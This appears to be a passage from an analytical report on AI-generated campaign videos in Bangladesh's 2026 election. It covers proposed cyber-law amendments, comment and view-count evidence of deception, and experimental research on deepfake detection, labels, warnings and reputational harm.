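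Bangladesh's recent history strengthens this objection. The Awami League government repeatedly used the Digital Security Act of 2018 to suppress dissent, and the interim government later replaced that act's successor. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who heads Dismislab's parent company, told Prothom Alo that the authorities would certainly abuse the new amendment, even though his company's fact-checkers had documented the AI videos.

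The government denied that it wanted to silence criticism. At the end of September, Manab Zamin reported that Home Minister Salahuddin Ahmed had distinguished constructive criticism from character assassination and offensive political language. The government also presented the changes as protection for women and young people. A law against sexualised AI images, which women candidates had faced during the campaign, would be easier to justify than a general ban on unverified claims.

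Longer prison sentences would also do little about the main weakness in January, which was that the authorities had no reliable way to identify anonymous makers or examine large numbers of videos. They could already fine and imprison people for deceptive campaign content. A clear labelling rule, a narrow ban on deceptive imitations of candidates and duties on platforms would have addressed the problem more directly, with less danger to ordinary political speech.

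The draft was still a proposal in late November, when Amnesty International objected to its powers over content "likely to" create religious or communal hatred. IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over potential misuse of Bangladesh's proposed cyber law* (2026) quotes Smriti Singh, Amnesty's regional director for South Asia, as saying that any restriction on speech must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and serve a legitimate aim.

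On 1 December, nearly eleven months after its first warning, the army issued another about AI-generated falsehoods directed against it and said it was trying to identify the people responsible, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026). The army still left much of the checking to viewers, advising them to look for inconsistencies in picture and sound and, if necessary, to use fact-checking services or AI detectors.

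## Whether the videos deceived or persuaded voters

Many Bangladeshis saw AI-generated campaign videos, and some thought they were real. Nobody knows how many viewers changed their opinion of a party or their vote because of the videos. Evidence that viewers believed a video does not show that it persuaded them, and viewers who think less of a party may still vote for it. In January 2026 Prothom Alo wrote that no research existed on what percentage of viewers believed such videos, and no later study appears to have measured this.

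### Views and comments

By 18 January the video of a man in army uniform had more than a million views, over 89,000 reactions, about 2,500 comments and 26,000 shares, according to Prothom Alo. Many people must have seen it, but fewer voters than the view count suggests, because one person can watch a video several times and some viewers are under 18. Some of the activity may not have come from real people. The EU Election Observation Mission saw signs of possible artificial amplification in the figures for the AI videos it found.

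The evidence that viewers believed the videos comes mainly from comments. One user commenting on the pro-Jamaat video of 5 January blessed the "little sister" for her understanding of religion. Another, commenting on the video of the old man in the market, thanked "uncle" and urged everyone to vote for the sheaf of paddy. Abrar and Islam found similar comments on other videos and took them as a sign that users thought the speakers were real.

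The blessing is fairly good evidence that this one user was deceived, since few people would bless someone they knew to be artificial. The thanks are harder to interpret, because a BNP supporter who knew that the old man was made with AI, or did not care, might write the same thing to help the campaign. Fake accounts can also post comments, and a page's administrators can delete any that point out the use of AI.

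Even if every comment was sincere, the commenters were a small, self-selected group of viewers. The army video had at most one comment for every 400 views, and the video of the woman with one arm had about one for every 800. People who were moved by a video may have been more likely to comment than people who recognised it as fake and scrolled past. The comments establish that the videos deceived some people, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

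### How often people recognise AI video

Experiments give a better idea of how easily such videos deceive people, although none took place in Bangladesh. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 short videos each, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5 per cent correctly, when guessing would have given 50 per cent.

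On average, participants predicted their own scores well but overestimated their rank relative to others by 12.8 percentile points. Those who were more certain of their answers than their accuracy justified tended to be more willing to share the videos. This correlation does not establish that overconfidence causes sharing.

Viewers were worse at recognising the kind of AI clip that Bangladeshi campaigners used. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 people to judge whether 36 clips were real, and the participants were right 60 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 43 per cent for the six clips that Veo 3 had made from written descriptions. They took these clips as real 57 per cent of the time, almost as often as genuine footage (64 per cent).

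Sarfraz and colleagues also conclude that viewers tended to assume a clip was synthetic, but by their own averages, participants answered "real" slightly more than half the time across all 36 clips, which suggests the opposite.

People's accuracy at spotting AI videos varies a good deal with the clips. In the user study for *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people were 75.3 per cent accurate on a set that included clips from earlier models and some obvious changes of visual style. Accuracy figures for those earlier models are probably too high for Veo 3.

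These experiments differ from a Bangladeshi Facebook feed in ways that could make AI videos harder or easier to spot. The American study and *Synthetic Realities* both removed the sound, so participants couldn't notice an unnatural voice. But the researchers had asked them to look for AI, which made them more alert than someone scrolling at home.

Research in South Asia is much more limited. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a survey of 73 people in Bangladesh, found large gaps in knowledge about deepfakes and low confidence in spotting them. In interviews for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), participants said they relied on social cues to judge what they saw. One participant, an NGO worker who had travelled around the country, said most people did not know such content could exist.

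Both studies support the concern about low AI literacy, but neither measured how often Bangladeshis mistake an AI video for a real one. *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026), from LUMS, a university in Lahore, describes an experiment on belief in audio deepfakes among people with low digital literacy, but gives no results. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a 2025 review that found that Western approaches dominate many studies of political deepfakes.

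### From belief to persuasion

Media scholar Sumon Rahman told Abrar and Islam that these videos "will undoubtedly impact voters" because most people lack AI literacy and, during elections, readily believe and share whatever favours their own side. He said this before the vote, and his second reason partly weakens his prediction. If BNP supporters believe the old man in the market because they already support BNP, the video has not won the party a vote, though it might make them keener to turn out or to campaign.

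*Preaching to the converted*, a study based on an experiment in an Indian post-election survey, proposes that false campaign claims could move people outside a party's base if they appeal to a shared social identity, while claims that people judge along party lines would appeal only to existing supporters. By this reasoning, a video of an invented Hindu or day labourer could persuade more new voters than one of a girl praising Tarique Rahman. However, the experiment did not test AI video.

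Abrar and Islam also write that global studies have "long established" that AI can influence users' decisions. As an example, they cite Fereniki Panagopoulou, a professor at Panteion University in Greece, without naming the work. In their summary, Panagopoulou finds that AI models can now understand emotions and the nuances of language, and that parties therefore use them to tailor messages to particular groups of voters.

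The summary mentions no experiment, sample or measured change in opinion, so it cannot support a claim that AI videos persuaded people. It also concerns content tailored to individual voters. The Bangladeshi pages posted their videos publicly, and nothing suggests that they made separate versions for different voters.

Global Voices writes that the fake photograph of Kayem with Osman Hadi's alleged killer "would majorly influence" the election, but the article gives no measurement of that influence.

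There is better evidence that deepfakes can damage real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues, with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Some participants watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. They found the videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but thought less of the politicians anyway.

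The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician, and it had mostly faded by the end of the week. Participants' wider political beliefs did not change. If deepfakes worked the same way in Bangladesh, one released in early January would have had little effect by the vote on 12 February, but one released the night before could still have influenced voters.

In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, which reports an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025) also found substantial harm to reputations from fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal, but not from fake text alone. Fact-checks reduced the harm in Dan's experiment, whereas in the earlier one they made people doubt the video but did not repair the politician's reputation.

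*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found in two randomised experiments that deepfakes were about as credible as other kinds of fake media. This is compatible with Dan's result, since a video can hurt a reputation more than a text does without being more widely believed.

Repetition may also matter, because Bangladeshi pages copied one another's videos. Sharon (2025), in *Singapore*, reports a study of 8,070 people in eight countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines but none in South Asia. People who had already encountered a deepfake were more likely to believe its claim. Repetition may not be the whole cause, because the people most inclined to believe a fake may also be the most likely to encounter it. In the American part of Hameleers' experiment, a second viewing further damaged Pelosi's reputation but did not make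 the video more believable.

### Labels and warnings

The missing labels matter most if labels would have changed what viewers thought. Experiments suggest that a label makes people doubt that a picture is authentic, but often has less effect on how much the message influences them. There appear to be no experiments on AI labels in South Asia.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six had real photographs and six had AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images, chosen at random, carried a label. Participants rated how likely it was that the event in each picture had happened, on a scale from 0 to 1. The label "AI-generated" lowered an image's rating by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect, and the label "Misleading" did not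 lower ratings by more.

Two other experiments found weaker effects on belief in the message. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think humans had played less part in creating political images, but did not affect whether they thought the content was true or wanted to engage with it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and found that labelling a written article made it seem less accurate but had few broader effects.

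The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label sometimes made false science posts seem more credible and true ones less so.

The clearest result on persuasion comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), which tested written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages were labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert, or had no label. According to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the labels made no difference even though most participants believed them.

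This result applies only partly to invented voters. A policy argument can be just as good when a machine writes it, so a label might not weaken the old man's point that a welfare card would help the poor. But it should still weaken his endorsement of BNP, because he is not a real voter.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested something closer to a false accusation. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people in the United States and Britain, participants watched a video in which an official confessed to taking a bribe or a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty because of what they saw in the video.

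| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped, but about half the people who saw it still relied on the deepfake. On a scale from −3 to +3, guilt ratings for the official's deepfake were 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a specific one. The rating was −0.29 in a control group that could not hear the confession over background noise. The warning removed about 63 per cent of the video's effect, but these proportions are rough because the groups had only 34 to 48 people.

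In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

The design may exaggerate this effect, because the official and the influencer were fictional. A participant could know the video was fake and still reason that, within the story, the official had taken the bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this problem. Their warning was also more explicit than Facebook's "AI info", which does not tell viewers that an event never happened. An ordinary platform label might therefore be less effective than the warning.

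*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a specific warning also only partly reduced a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt. The deepfake had more influence when the witness spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, perhaps because people detect fakes better in a familiar accent. If so, Bangladeshis may notice a fake Bangla voice more easily than experiments with foreign voices suggest.

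### The implied authenticity effect on Facebook

When a platform labels some AI content, people may assume that unlabelled content is real, which researchers call the *implied authenticity effect*. This could be a problem on Facebook, where about 40 per cent of the AI videos in Dismislab's sample had a label in the main app. A viewer who had seen the label on one video of an invented voter might have trusted an unlabelled video more as a result.

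Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured this effect. People who saw labels on some images rated the unlabelled ones 0.019 higher on the 0-to-1 scale (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect.

Their figures allow a rough calculation. If a share *p* of AI posts has a label, the average change in how authentic AI posts seem is

−0.091*p* + 0.019(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.4, as on Facebook, the result is −0.025. The labels alone would give −0.036, so the extra trust in unlabelled posts cancels about a third of the benefit. The two effects balance when *p* is about 0.17. YouTube's share in Dismislab's sample was only 5.5 per cent, below that point. But the formula assumes that every viewer has seen some labels, and with so few labels on YouTube, many viewers would have seen none.

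The calculation probably overstates the harm, because the 0.019 increase is an average for real and AI images together. For unlabelled AI images alone, the increase was 0.011, which was not statistically significant. For real photographs it was 0.024, and greater trust in real photographs is a benefit. The participants were also young, well-educated Germans looking at still images, so the figures may not hold for video in Bangladesh.

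Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, found that it did. In *It Works When It Works*, the total effect was close to zero because seeing labels also made people more sceptical in general, which offset the increase in perceived authenticity.

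Facebook showed no labels on the web or in Facebook Lite, so unlabelled videos could not seem more credible there by comparison with labelled ones. People using those versions also missed the direct benefit of the labels, which was the larger effect in the German experiment.

### Online reach and the election result

The alliance with the larger online audience lost the election. The EU observers counted 129 million views for Jamaat and the NCP and 13 million for BNP. BNP won 209 seats, Jamaat 68 and the NCP six. BNP-leaning accounts had mocked Jamaat as an "internet bubble party", and the result might seem to prove them right.

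Comparing the parties' view counts with their seat totals does not show that AI videos had no effect. The view counts cover all kinds of content, most of it probably made without AI. A party can also build a large audience among people who already support it, or who cannot vote. The seat totals exaggerate the difference between the parties, because the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins the seat. BNP took about 70 per cent of the seats with 50 per cent of the vote.

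To measure the videos' effect on the vote, researchers would need to know how Jamaat would have done without them. They cannot know this, because there was no comparable election without AI videos. Jamaat won 31.8 per cent of the vote. If it would otherwise have won 30 per cent, the videos added 1.8 points to its share, and if it would have won 33 per cent, they reduced it by 1.2 points.

Jamaat's vote share would very likely have risen even without AI videos, because the Awami League was absent in 2026 and Jamaat was leading its own alliance. Its supporters could point to a rise of about 27 points since 2008, but in that election Jamaat stood in a limited number of constituencies as BNP's ally.

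The view counts make a decisive national effect unlikely. The 173 AI videos that the EU observers found had about 23 million views. If each viewer watched five of them, they had 4.6 million viewers. If all of those viewers were voters and 1 per cent changed their vote, that would be 46,000 people, or about 150 per constituency, which would matter only in a very close race.

BNP's lead over Jamaat was about 13.6 million votes. Erasing it would have required 6.8 million people to switch from BNP to Jamaat, which is more than the total number of viewers in this example. The true audience was larger, because the observers missed many videos, and the 1 per cent figure is invented. But even a much larger effect would have left BNP well ahead in votes.

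### Harms that do not depend on votes

An AI video can do harm even if nobody votes differently. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in the politics of Taiwan and India, argues that focusing narrowly on hostile deception obscures many other uses and misuses. In Bangladesh, one of these was using AI videos to invent support from minority groups.

The invented Hindus who endorse Jamaat appear to speak for real Hindus, who did not choose them as representatives. Viewers may conclude that Hindus have taken sides in a dispute between the two main parties, which could expose real Hindus to reprisals.

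Hindus had few opportunities to correct this impression. The EU observers found that private television channels occasionally mentioned about 20 Hindu candidates, and that broadcasters gave no substantive coverage to minorities' fears for their safety. Meanwhile, over 100 Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters" spread fabricated stories portraying Hindu and Christian men as sexual predators. The observers do not connect these groups with the AI videos, and nobody has measured how the videos affected attitudes towards Hindus.

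False content can also lead to violence. On 18 December 2025, attackers set fire to the offices of The Daily Star and Prothom Alo, endangering at least 29 journalists. The EU observers blamed online disinformation and hate speech but did not mention AI videos as a cause.

AI videos may also make people distrust real footage. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or an AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. People who believed that an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate its quality highly, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

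*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, suggests that limited exposure to AI can lead people to overestimate what it can do and so dismiss genuine evidence. This is an assumption that the study did not measure, and no comparable figures exist for Bangladesh. Still, it implies that low AI literacy could make some voters too trusting and others too suspicious.

Warnings can add to the suspicion. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt score for the real recording of the official from 2.18 to 1.49. They therefore advise against general warnings. Bangladesh's army and Election Commission both issued broad warnings about AI content during the campaign. Identifying particular false videos would have been less likely to make voters doubt real ones.
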